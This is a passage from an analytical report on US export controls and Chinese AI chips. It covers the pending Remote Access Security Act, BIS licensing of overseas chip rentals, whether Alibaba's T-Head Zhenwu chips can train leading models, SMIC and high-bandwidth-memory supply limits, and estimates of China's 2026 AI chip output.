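Congress could close the gap for data centres on American soil with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill would add remote access to the activities BIS can regulate under the main export control law, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It covers a foreign person's use of an American-controlled item over a network, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, wherever the chip is, without relying on a shipment or change of use.

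The bill would restrict nothing until BIS wrote rules on which chips, customers and uses need a licence, and BIS could make those rules narrow or broad. The Senate's version mentions the training of models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or surveillance that undermines human rights.

In March that version was waiting in the Senate Banking Committee, with two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. On 4 December Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill among pending legislation. Time is short, because bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the House would have to pass this one again. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought the Senate might use unanimous consent, which is quick but lets a single senator block the bill.

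The November rule has made the bill less urgent, because BIS has already restricted the overseas rentals that worried most of the bill's supporters. But it has also made the bill more useful, because if Chinese companies switch to data centres in Virginia or Texas, BIS will need either the new power in the bill or an unusually broad reading of its existing powers to stop them.

### Figures that would settle the size of the loss

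The most important figure is the number of licences BIS grants to data centres that already serve Chinese companies, once the 90 days end on 17 February 2027. The decision on the ByteDance cluster in Johor could matter more than all the others together. BIS normally keeps individual applications confidential, so news of its decisions may come from the operators. As a listed company, Oracle would probably have to tell its investors if it lost a tenant of that size.

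BIS could also publish the total computing power described in operators' licence applications, a figure that would be better than any of the estimates above. The new reports on shipments to American-owned data centres will not cover the chips already there, but the applications should.

If Tencent recovers money from its prepaid contracts, it may disclose an amount that can be used to estimate the computing power it lost. At $7.19 an hour, a B300 costs about $63,000 a year to rent, so each billion yuan returned would correspond to about 2,400 B300s for a year, or more if Tencent had negotiated a lower price. Rental prices after February will also help in estimating the loss. If BIS refuses most licences and Chinese companies really were renting a million H100-equivalents, a lot of capacity should come onto the market at once, and prices in Asia should fall by much more than 7%.

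## Whether T-Head chips can train a leading model

Alibaba can replace rented Nvidia chips with its own only if T-Head's chips can train large models, and outsiders have little evidence on whether they can. Alibaba does not appear to have published a technical report on training with them, so the evidence is limited to T-Head's incomplete specifications and other companies' experience with other Chinese chips, mostly Huawei's.

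"Leading" could mean the best in China or the best in the world, and the first is a much easier target. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that drew Washington's attention to overseas rentals, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that its pre-training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, twice as many as the 100-billion-parameter run worked out earlier. The estimate relies on an assumed amount of training data, because K3's developer, Moonshot, has not disclosed the real figure.

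### T-Head's specifications

The table compares T-Head's chips with three of Nvidia's. Arithmetic speeds are in trillions of 16-bit operations a second, and Nvidia's are dense figures.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | Smallest number format | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed per chip | Chips per supernode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhenwu 810E | Not published | Not published | 96 GB | Not published | 700 GB/s | Not published |
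| Zhenwu M890 | 600 (dense or not unclear) | 4-bit | 144 GB | Not published | 800 GB/s | 128 |
| Zhenwu V900 | Not published | 4-bit | 216 GB | Not published | 1,200 GB/s | Not published |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 8-bit | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 8 (one server) |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 8-bit | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 8 (one server) |
| Nvidia B300 | About 2,500 | 4-bit | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 72 |

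*T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip* (Chen, 2026) gives the 810E's figures, and *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA’s Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip* (Mujtaba) gives the M890's. The V900's figures come from T-Head's own specification sheet, according to *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

It is unclear whether the M890's reported 600 trillion operations a second is its dense speed or its speed in a mode that skips some zeros. Mujtaba calls the chip's speed comparable to that of Nvidia's older A100 and three times that of the H20. The A100 does 312 trillion dense operations a second, or 624 trillion in the zero-skipping mode. The A100 comparison therefore fits best if T-Head also counted that mode, which would put the M890's dense speed at about 300 trillion, twice the H20's. If 600 trillion is the dense speed, it is four times the H20's. Peddie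 gives the same number in *Alibaba's T-Head builds China's Nvidia alternative* but doesn't specify the mode. The M890 has either about 30% or about 60% of an H200's speed, so a training run would need either about three times as many M890s as H200s or fewer than twice as many.

Alibaba has said only that the V900 is three times as fast as the M890. Downing (2026), in *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*, noted that the company had not given even a theoretical speed. Tripling the two possible M890 figures gives 900 or 1,800 trillion operations a second, which is 36% or 72% of a B300's speed. But chipmakers often quote such multiples for whichever number format improved most, so the gain at 16 bits could be smaller.

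Industry insiders described the 810E as comparable to the H20, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's T-Head unveils self-developed AI chip Zhenwu 810E* (2026), but the H20 is a weak chip for training.

T-Head hasn't published memory bandwidth for any of the three chips. The M890's 144 GB would typically consist of six stacks of HBM3, each delivering up to about 0.8 terabytes a second. If that guess is right, the M890 would have nearly 5 terabytes a second of bandwidth, about the same as an H200.

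The M890 looks better as a supernode, though mainly for inference. The supernode's 128 chips have 18.4 terabytes of memory, close to the 20.7 terabytes in Nvidia's rack of 72 B300s, and about four-fifths of the rack's combined link speed. Their combined arithmetic speed is only 21% or 43% of the rack's. Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance* reports that T-Head's switch connects 64 chips, half a supernode, at full speed. It is unclear how quickly chips in different halves can communicate.

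Huawei has gone further than T-Head in linking many chips to make up for the weakness of each one. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips, each about a third as fast as one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculated that the system had almost twice the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's 72-chip rack of the time. Huawei's newer supernode holds 1,024 chips, eight times as many as T-Head's.

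According to an unsigned article from March, *Alibaba admits its AI chips are inferior* (2026), Alibaba conceded that its chips trailed Nvidia's and AMD's and might never catch up. It planned to compensate by tailoring its hardware and software to each other.

### Where new chips fail in training

A developer first has to spread the model over enough chips to hold it. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 5-trillion-parameter model would fill about 560 M890s (more than four supernodes) or 370 V900s. Engineers can split the grids of numbers within each layer across chips, or put different layers on different chips. Most of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few. Engineers can put the experts on different chips too, but then tokens have to travel to their experts and back in layer after layer.

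When chips have little memory, the model has to be cut into more pieces, and each cut creates traffic between the chips. Memory was the main bottleneck when the Chinese delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat-2.0 model on Chinese chips, because each chip had much less of it than Nvidia's H800, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM*. Meituan split the work in six ways and grouped the chips into supernodes of up to 48 machines. It says the grouping made pre-training about 30% faster, as Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report.

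The M890's 144 GB of memory should make this problem milder for Alibaba, but slow links between chips could still slow training. For an earlier model, LongCat-Flash, Meituan split each batch of tokens in two so the chips could work on one half while the other was in transit. This cut the communication that the chips could not overlap with calculation from 25.3% to 8.4%, according to BestHub's *How LongCat‑Flash Achieves Record Speed and Efficiency for a 560B MoE Model*.

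Most runs also train many copies of the model at once, and after every step the copies have to combine their corrections, called gradients. Suppose each copy has 100 billion parameters split across 16 chips, and each gradient takes up two bytes. Every chip then has 12.5 gigabytes of gradients and, with the usual method of combining them, has to send about twice that. This takes half a second per step over a network connection of 50 gigabytes a second. Engineers avoid most of the delay by sending the first gradients while the chip is still calculating the rest. On a new chip, communication may slow the calculation, or the communication software may work well on a hundred chips but badly on ten thousand.

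Coordinating chips can be difficult even at a fairly small scale. A Chinese team trained an image generator on 224 K100 chips from the Chinese designer Hygon, and its *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes significant communication overhead when 56 servers had to combine their gradients. According to 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, an executive at the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads compared 256 chips to an orchestra whose musicians all play well alone but still have to play together.

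Number formats are a less visible risk. Numbers with fewer bits make arithmetic faster and take less memory, but are less precise. In the 16-bit format most common in training, adding 0.001 to 1 gives exactly 1, so a small correction to a parameter can be lost. Engineers therefore usually keep a more precise copy of the parameters and use the less precise format only for multiplications. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so blocks of numbers share a scaling factor that keeps them within range.

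The errors can build up for days before the model's predictions suddenly get worse, which engineers call a loss spike. The cause may be inside the chip. While training V3, DeepSeek found that Nvidia's H800 kept too few digits when adding up long lists of 8-bit products, and had to move the running totals elsewhere. T-Head says it reworked the V900's arithmetic unit to be more precise at 8 and 4 bits, and added more scaling formats. These changes make sense for training, but they cannot show whether a long run on the chip stays stable.

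A new chip can also give slightly different results for the same calculation than the Nvidia chip on which engineers developed the model. China Telecom's AI institute and Huawei checked for this by comparing individual operations, and then the whole system, across types of hardware and ways of splitting the model (*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE*, 2025). Alibaba would have to do similar work to move Qwen from Nvidia to T-Head.

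Hardware failures are unavoidable in large training runs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. After each interruption, the cluster has to repeat the work done since the last saved copy. Saving more often reduces the repeated work, but each save also takes time. According to BestHub, Meituan cut the pause for each save to between two and four seconds on LongCat-Flash and kept the system available for training 98.48% of the time.

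Some faults don't stop the run. If a chip flips a bit, the wrong number can spread to every other chip at the next exchange of gradients. Meituan used software that detects such flips, according to Tabbit's summary of the company's technical blog. Meituan also made calculations deterministic, so that the same inputs always give exactly the same result. Ordinary parallel arithmetic doesn't guarantee this, because rounding depends on the order in which chips add numbers. With deterministic calculations, engineers can repeat a suspicious step on other chips to learn whether the hardware or the model was at fault.

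All of this depends on software, where Nvidia has its biggest lead. Its CUDA platform supplies fast routines for almost every operation a model uses, and tools for finding errors. A new chip needs its own version of each routine, and one slow or faulty version can hold up the whole model. T-Head released its software stack, SAIL, as open source in July (Chen 2026, *From Single Cards to Full Systems*), so outside developers have had less than five months to find and fix faults in it.

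T-Head may have an easier start than Huawei. Press reports in 2025 said that engineers could reuse programs written for Nvidia hardware on a new Alibaba chip. But reused programs may still run slowly or give wrong results. Hygon's K100 works with software written for AMD's chips, yet the JuZhou team still had to upgrade the manufacturer's software, patch individual operations and check the gradients from end to end.

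### A single cluster of 500,000 chips

Alibaba Cloud's claim that a V900 cluster can grow to 500,000 chips depends on what 凤凰网科技 calls an entirely new network design, which Alibaba Cloud has not published. The most obvious difficulty is reliability. If V900s interrupted a run as often per chip as Meta's H100s did, a run on all 500,000 would be interrupted about every six minutes. Restarting the whole cluster each time would leave almost no time for training, so the software would have to isolate a faulty supernode and continue without it, and the network would have to route around broken links.

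It would also be difficult to give every chip enough work between exchanges. Developers can't enlarge the batch of text in each step indefinitely, because beyond some size the extra text barely improves the correction. With a batch of 100 million tokens and a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, 10,000 chips with an H200's speed and 40% utilisation would take 15 seconds per step. 500,000 such chips would take 0.3 seconds, and each would process only 200 tokens before the copies had to combine their gradients again. The half-second exchange worked out above would then take longer than the calculation.

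A cluster of 500,000 chips would also draw 700 megawatts if each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, as the H100 does. Alibaba might have to spread the chips over several buildings, which would lengthen the connections and add layers of switches.

Alibaba could make good use of the cluster without solving all these problems. It could divide the chips among dozens of training runs, experiments and inference services, and move supernodes between them as demand changed. Training a leading Chinese model does not require half a million chips in one run.

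### Models already trained on Chinese chips

Huawei has published detailed accounts of training on its own Ascend chips since 2021, when it used 2,048 of them for PanGu-α, a model with up to 200 billion parameters. In 2025 it reported utilisation above 50% when training Pangu Ultra, which uses all of its 135 billion parameters for every token, on 8,192 chips. On about 6,000 chips, it reported 30% for Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture of experts that uses 39 billion of its 718 billion parameters for each token. Moving tokens between experts probably explains much of the drop. Huawei's engineers know the chips better than anyone, so an ordinary customer should expect lower utilisation.

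The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers at its offices. The reported problems were instability, slow links between chips and weaker software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference.

Its progress since then has mostly been in inference and post-training. DeepSeek released a preview of V4, optimised for Ascend, in April 2026, and Reuters later reported that some of the training had run on Ascend chips. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei said which stage. In a leaked talk with investors in July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company's allocation was about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham concluded that this many chips could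 handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training, but found no proof that V4 was pre-trained on them.

The Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had adjusted all the parameters of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model in post-training on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This tested splitting a large model across chips and exchanging gradients, but on a small cluster and with far less text than pre-training requires. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported at the time that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding in inference but still struggling with training.

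DeepSeek reportedly plans to go further and train V5 on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes this to STAR Market Daily, a Chinese newspaper that cited several people in the industry. On 1 December DeepSeek also released the software it uses to run models on Ascend. Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026) reported that the company considered the chips proven for inference. DeepSeek has made no comparable statement about pre-training.

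Meituan has provided the best evidence that Chinese chips can handle pre-training. Its *LongCat-2.0* page describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them used for each token. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens, entirely on supernodes of specialised AI chips, and never had to return to an earlier saved copy because training had gone wrong. If the account is right, this is a large advance on 2025, when DeepSeek reportedly could not finish a training run on Chinese chips.

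Meituan did not name the chips. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* says there were more than 50,000, all Chinese-made. XYZ Labs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, notes that Meituan's official material gives no total and that the common claim that they were Ascend 910Cs comes from press reports and guesswork. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham make a good case that they were not. Meituan said each chip had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes, while a 910C has 128. The older Ascend 910B has 64 and fits better.

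They also checked whether the run was physically plausible. With 48 billion parameters and 35 trillion tokens, the 6ND rule (six operations per parameter per token) gives about 10²⁵ operations. Assuming Huawei's 30% utilisation and allowing for time lost to failures, they estimated about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. This is consistent with Meituan's own description, "millions of accelerator-days". About 10,000 H200s at 40% utilisation would finish the same run in about 29 days, so Meituan probably used around five times as many chips as it would have needed with H200s.

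LongCat-2.0 is a good model, though not among the world's best. Meituan measured its score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, at 59.5, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The rivals' scores came from their own developers, who may have used a different test setup. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report that third-party benchmarks placed LongCat-2.0 near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models. These results don't show that the chips limited the model's quality, since the training data, the model's design and the size of the training run also matter.

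China Telecom has trained several models on Ascend chips. Its TeleChat3 series ranged from 105 billion to over a trillion parameters, and its report describes speed rising almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to several thousand. In November 2026 it released Xing4.1-Preview, a 285-billion-parameter model trained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*, calls it the largest open model trained on a wholly Chinese system, but LongCat-2.0 is also open and more than five times as large. China Telecom redesigned the model's architecture to suit the 910C, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026). Meituan appears to have done the same for its chips.

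### How much of this carries over to T-Head

LongCat-2.0 is the best reason to believe Wu. Meituan probably used chips with 64 gigabytes of memory, so Alibaba's engineers should have an easier job with the M890's 144. The M890 is also at least roughly as fast as a 910B, even if its 600 trillion operations a second is not a dense figure. Alibaba has years of practice with T-Head hardware, too. T-Head's roadmap dates the 810E to the second quarter of 2024, well before its public launch, and Caixin Global's *Alibaba's New Processor Shows Applications Are Key to AI Chip Success* (2026) reports clusters of more than 10,000 of these chips. Operating those clusters should have exposed many of the kinds of faults that stopped DeepSeek on Ascend.

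Meituan and China Telecom also trained large models, although they could adapt only the model and some of the software, whereas Alibaba can change the chip as well.

T-Head's chips may also be able to train a leading Chinese model. If Alibaba can put 50,000 M890s in one cluster, they could finish a run the size of Kimi K3's in about six weeks, assuming 30% utilisation and a quarter of the time lost to failures. That estimate treats 600 trillion operations per second as the chip's dense speed. If it is not, the run would take about twelve weeks.

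But none of the precedents involved T-Head chips, and experience with one kind of chip carries over only partly to another because the routines, communication software and hardware faults are different. Huawei has published papers on its training runs since 2021. Alibaba has had 10,000-chip clusters for about a year and has apparently not described any large model trained on one. It may have commercial reasons for that, but it is preparing to sell shares in T-Head and would benefit from publishing a successful run on the 810E. The simplest explanation is that it mostly used the 810E for inference and smaller training jobs.

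The M890 is also new. Its supernodes have been available to customers only since August, so Alibaba probably had only a few months' experience with large clusters of them by the time of Wu's statement. T-Head's May roadmap scheduled the V900 for the third quarter of 2027, but Alibaba has since brought it forward by two quarters. That gives its engineers less time to find faults before the chip is needed for the largest Qwen models.

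Developing a model also takes far more computing than its final training run. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the final run may be a fifth or less of the total, with the rest going to experiments, smaller trial models and post-training. They believed in the summer that DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserved Nvidia chips for their most important training. If Alibaba did its experiments on Nvidia chips and only the final run on T-Head's, Wu's statement would be true, but Alibaba would still need Nvidia chips to develop its next model.

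Catching up with the best American models would be much harder. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a B300, in the version for Nvidia's 72-chip racks, does eight to ten times as much training work as a current Ascend chip, although its raw arithmetic is only about five times as fast. The rest of the gap comes from time lost to waiting, failures and restarts. If T-Head's chips lose as large a share of their speed in practice as Ascend chips do, a V900 would do between a fifth and a little under half of a B300's training work. That would be good progress, but Nvidia will have moved on to newer chips by the time Alibaba has V900s in quantity. McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's plans in *China's AI Chip Deficit* and found the gap between them widening.

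On this evidence, T-Head's chips can probably complete a pre-training run as large as LongCat-2.0's, though it would take considerable extra chips and engineering. A run the size of Kimi K3's looks feasible but is unproven. Nothing published so far suggests that T-Head's chips could train a model as good as the best American ones while American developers use Nvidia's newest chips.

### What Alibaba could disclose

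A technical report on the next Qwen would settle most of the question if it gave the number and type of chips, the parameters used per token, the number of training tokens, the training time and the utilisation. Readers could check these figures against one another, because the chips' peak speed multiplied by their number, the utilisation and the training time should roughly equal 6ND, or six times the parameters used per token times the number of training tokens. Alibaba therefore could not easily exaggerate one figure without making another implausible. Utilisation of 30% or more on at least 10,000 chips would put T-Head level with Huawei's published result for a mixture-of-experts model. Utilisation of 10% would mean that Alibaba was making up for poor software with a very large number of chips.

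The failure rate is almost as important. Alibaba could report how often the run stopped, how long each restart took and how often engineers had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model because of a loss spike. Meituan reported no such returns but gave no failure rate, so even for LongCat-2.0 it is unclear how much time the cluster wasted. Alibaba should also say whether it used T-Head chips for pre-training from the beginning, and which chips it used for the experiments before pre-training.

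Alibaba Cloud rents M890 supernodes to the public, so outsiders could measure the chips' dense arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and link performance themselves in an afternoon, and publish the results if the rental terms allow it. Training a small mixture-of-experts model on several supernodes for a week would take more money and skill, but it would give the first independent figure for utilisation on T-Head chips.

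## Whether China can make enough AI chips, and whether the curbs speed that up

Alibaba would need about 50,000 M890s in one cluster to train a model the size of Kimi K3 in six to twelve weeks, and T-Head can probably supply that many. T-Head had shipped 560,000 AI chips by May 2026. That is probably the total for the whole Zhenwu line, as devtake's *Alibaba's new Zhenwu M890 chip is 3x faster* reports. Peddie gives it as the figure for the M890 alone, but that chip had only just launched. The earlier summary of Alibaba's results gave 470,000. If the two counts were about three months apart, T-Head was shipping roughly 30,000 chips a month.

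At that rate, 50,000 chips is less than two months' output. But T-Head also has to supply chips for Alibaba's inference and cloud customers, and every other large Chinese company wants more chips from the same few factories.

### Who makes T-Head's chips

Chip designers almost everywhere use American software, and the US government blocked its sale to China for about five weeks in mid-2025. A foundry prints the finished design on silicon wafers, a memory maker supplies the HBM, and a packager joins the processor and the memory.

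Alibaba has not named the foundry or the manufacturing process for the M890. According to devtake, most people assume it is the 7-nanometre process of SMIC, China's largest foundry. (Names like "7-nanometre" are labels for generations of technology and no longer measure anything on the chip.)

The export rules support that assumption. If the M890 does 600 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, its TPP is 9,600. If the dense speed is half that, its TPP is 4,800, exactly where the US controls begin. The V900 should have about three times the M890's TPP. A foundry outside China that uses American technology, as TSMC and Samsung do, could not lawfully make either chip for Alibaba without a US licence. Press reports in 2025 said that Alibaba had moved production of its newest AI chip from Taiwan's TSMC to a Chinese manufacturer. SMIC is the only Chinese foundry with a long record of making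 chips of this class in volume, so it very probably makes the M890 and will make the V900.

The V900's schedule looks tight. Wu said in August that T-Head's second-generation chip would tape out and enter production in the second half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026). Tape-out is when a designer sends the finished design to the foundry. Wu presumably meant the V900, which is due in mass production by the end of March. A wafer typically spends three months or more in an advanced factory. If the first chips have a serious fault, T-Head will have to correct the design and wait for another batch, which will probably delay mass production.

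### What SMIC can print

Foundries print circuits by using light to project a mask's pattern onto the wafer. The most advanced foundries use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. SMIC has to use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Since 2023, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States have restricted sales of the better DUV machines and other advanced equipment.

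One DUV exposure can print lines no closer than about 76 nanometres apart. SMIC makes finer patterns in several passes (multi-patterning), but each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and found wires only 32.5 nanometres apart. SMIC made the processor with N+3, its third-generation 7-nanometre process, which is about as dense as the N6 process TSMC introduced in 2020. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that the processor is still much less energy-efficient than its foreign rivals.

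A phone processor is also much easier to make than an AI chip because it is smaller, and a smaller piece of silicon is less likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the share of good chips (the yield) is e^(−AD), where A is the area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 66% for a phone processor of 1.4 square centimetres and 17% for an AI processor of 6 square centimetres, though designers can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the broken parts. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded for this reason that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips.

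That judgement is about SMIC's newest process. Huawei and Cambricon, China's best-known independent AI chip designer, have been using the previous one. Even with that older process, only about one in five of Cambricon's best chips were usable, Bloomberg reported in December 2025. T-Head probably uses the older process too. If so, the V900's threefold gain comes mainly from more silicon per chip, better design and lower-precision arithmetic, and each chip will take up more of SMIC's capacity than an M890.

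SMIC can still expand because Chinese foundries bought large amounts of foreign equipment before each round of controls, and Chinese suppliers now make good machines for several steps other than lithography. SemiAnalysis describes US regulators and Chinese chipmakers as playing cat and mouse over foreign equipment. Congress may tighten the rules again. Nanos and colleagues list the MATCH Act among the pending bills. It would press allied governments to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment.

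### High-bandwidth memory

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably a tighter limit than SMIC's production capacity. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, called HBM the bottleneck for Huawei in September 2025. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM. The United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had built up stocks before then.

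Those stocks do not seem to have been enough. Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). In September Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50%, as memory costs made it harder to increase production.

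T-Head has not disclosed where the M890's 144 gigabytes of HBM come from, but the memory is presumably foreign, because no Chinese manufacturer yet makes HBM in volume (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). Huawei ships chips with its own brand of HBM but has not said who makes it.

China's main hope is CXMT, which makes ordinary computer memory and had 10% of that market worldwide in the second quarter. In October it sent samples of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200, to T-Head and Cambricon, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026). CXMT has since begun limited production.

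CXMT's yield on stacked memory is 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, two people told Reuters. CXMT is good at making the individual memory chips. The Chinese trade newspaper CENA put its yield on one mature process at 80% in May. The difficulty is probably in the stacking, because one failed layer ruins the whole stack. If a stack has eight layers and each goes on correctly 95.6% of the time, 70% of the finished stacks work, but if each goes on correctly 84% of the time, only 25% do. So CXMT could improve quickly, since raising the success rate per layer from 84% to 90% would lift the yield to 43%.

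CXMT's current HBM3E yield is 25%, so it has to build four stacks to get one good one. A V900 has 216 gigabytes of memory, which would take six of the largest HBM3E stacks. CXMT would therefore have to build four million stacks to get the million good ones needed for about 167,000 V900s. One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation and would cost more than foreign equivalents.

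In May, CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3, the older type, in 2027, so limited production of HBM3E in late 2026 is ahead of schedule. But chip designers usually test a new memory for months before relying on it, so the first V900s will probably use foreign HBM. CXMT is more likely to matter to T-Head from late 2027.

T-Head can get more computing out of the memory it has. Its V900 has 1.5 times the memory of the M890 and three times the speed, so it does twice as much arithmetic per gigabyte. This helps training more than inference, which is often limited by memory.

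### Packaging

The packager mounts the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin slice of silicon that connects them with thousands of tiny wires. These wires are much coarser than those inside the processor, so Chinese packagers can make them with equipment that is easier to get. Biren, a Shanghai chip designer, already uses Chinese companies for both manufacturing and packaging, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026).

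Mistakes at this stage are expensive, though, because one badly attached part can waste a good processor and all the scarce memory packaged with it. A V900 would combine at least one processor with six stacks of memory. If there are seven parts and each is attached correctly 98% of the time, 13% of the finished chips will fail.

### How many chips China is making

Huawei and Cambricon together should make more than a million AI chips in 2026 if their plans work out, according to J.P. Morgan and SemiAnalysis estimates in 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. This fits the plans Bloomberg reported in 2025. Huawei aimed to make 600,000 Ascend 910Cs and up to 1.6 million processor dies in all, enough for 800,000 two-die chips. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 chips.

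The table converts these plans into H100-equivalents. T-Head's figure assumes that it maintained its spring rate all year. The row for other makers, such as Hygon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Biren, is a guess.

| Maker | Chips in 2026 | Speed of each (H100 = 1) | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei | 600,000 to 800,000 | 0.8 | 480,000 to 640,000 |
| Cambricon | 500,000 | 0.3 | 150,000 |
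| T-Head | 360,000 | 0.15 (810E) to 0.6 (M890) | 54,000 to 216,000 |
| Others | 300,000 | 0.3 | 90,000 |
| Total | 1.8 to 2.0 million | | 0.8 to 1.1 million |

In these estimates Huawei makes about 60% of China's domestic computing power. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, also projects roughly 60% for Huawei, but as a share of the whole Chinese market, including foreign chips.

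Nvidia makes far more. In October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected it to ship 20 million GPUs of its two newest generations by the end of 2026, including the 6 million it had already shipped. Huang counted each chip as two GPUs, so the remaining 14 million GPUs are 7 million chips. At two and a half H100s each, they have the computing power of 17.5 million H100s, or about 14 million when scaled to a full year. China's output in 2026 is therefore about 6% to 8% of Nvidia's, and probably less if Nvidia has beaten Huang's forecast. McGuire put Huawei's output alone at about 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

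Alibaba and Tencent stand to lose the computing power they rent abroad. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that Chinese companies rented about a million H100-equivalents there, so replacing all of it would take roughly all of China's 2026 chip output. The Chinese chips would also lose more of their speed in training than the rented ones, and Chinese companies had wanted them in addition to the rented chips.

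Output should rise in 2027, but forecasts of how much depend heavily on memory. Huawei plans to launch its Ascend 960DT in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If the new Huawei and T-Head chips do twice as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as the old ones, the total computing power of the chips China makes could roughly double without any more HBM. It could grow faster if CXMT's yield improves or unofficial supplies hold up, or fall short if stocks of foreign HBM run out first.

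Forecasts of market share are a poor guide to output. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports analysts' expectations for Chinese chips, with Cambricon and Huawei gaining the most. But Chinese makers could reach a 90% share without making more chips if Nvidia sold almost nothing in China.

### What the foundry provision does to Chinese designers

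The November rule could reduce the supply of Chinese-designed chips in the short term by making it harder for Chinese designers without BIS approval to use foundries and packagers abroad.

TSMC and Samsung suspended supplies to China after the rule came out, according to a secondary report, Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026). The suspension may last only until they have checked which customers the rule affects. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, also cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to the same report.

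Several Chinese designers quickly reassured investors. Biren said it had already replaced foreign components and services with domestic or in-house ones. Iluvatar CoreX said its production was normal. Enflame, Tencent's best-known chip partner, said it was working with Chinese companies "to develop" data-centre chips through a domestic supply chain. That wording does not make clear whether the chips Enflame sells now still depend on foreign factories, which is an important question for Tencent.

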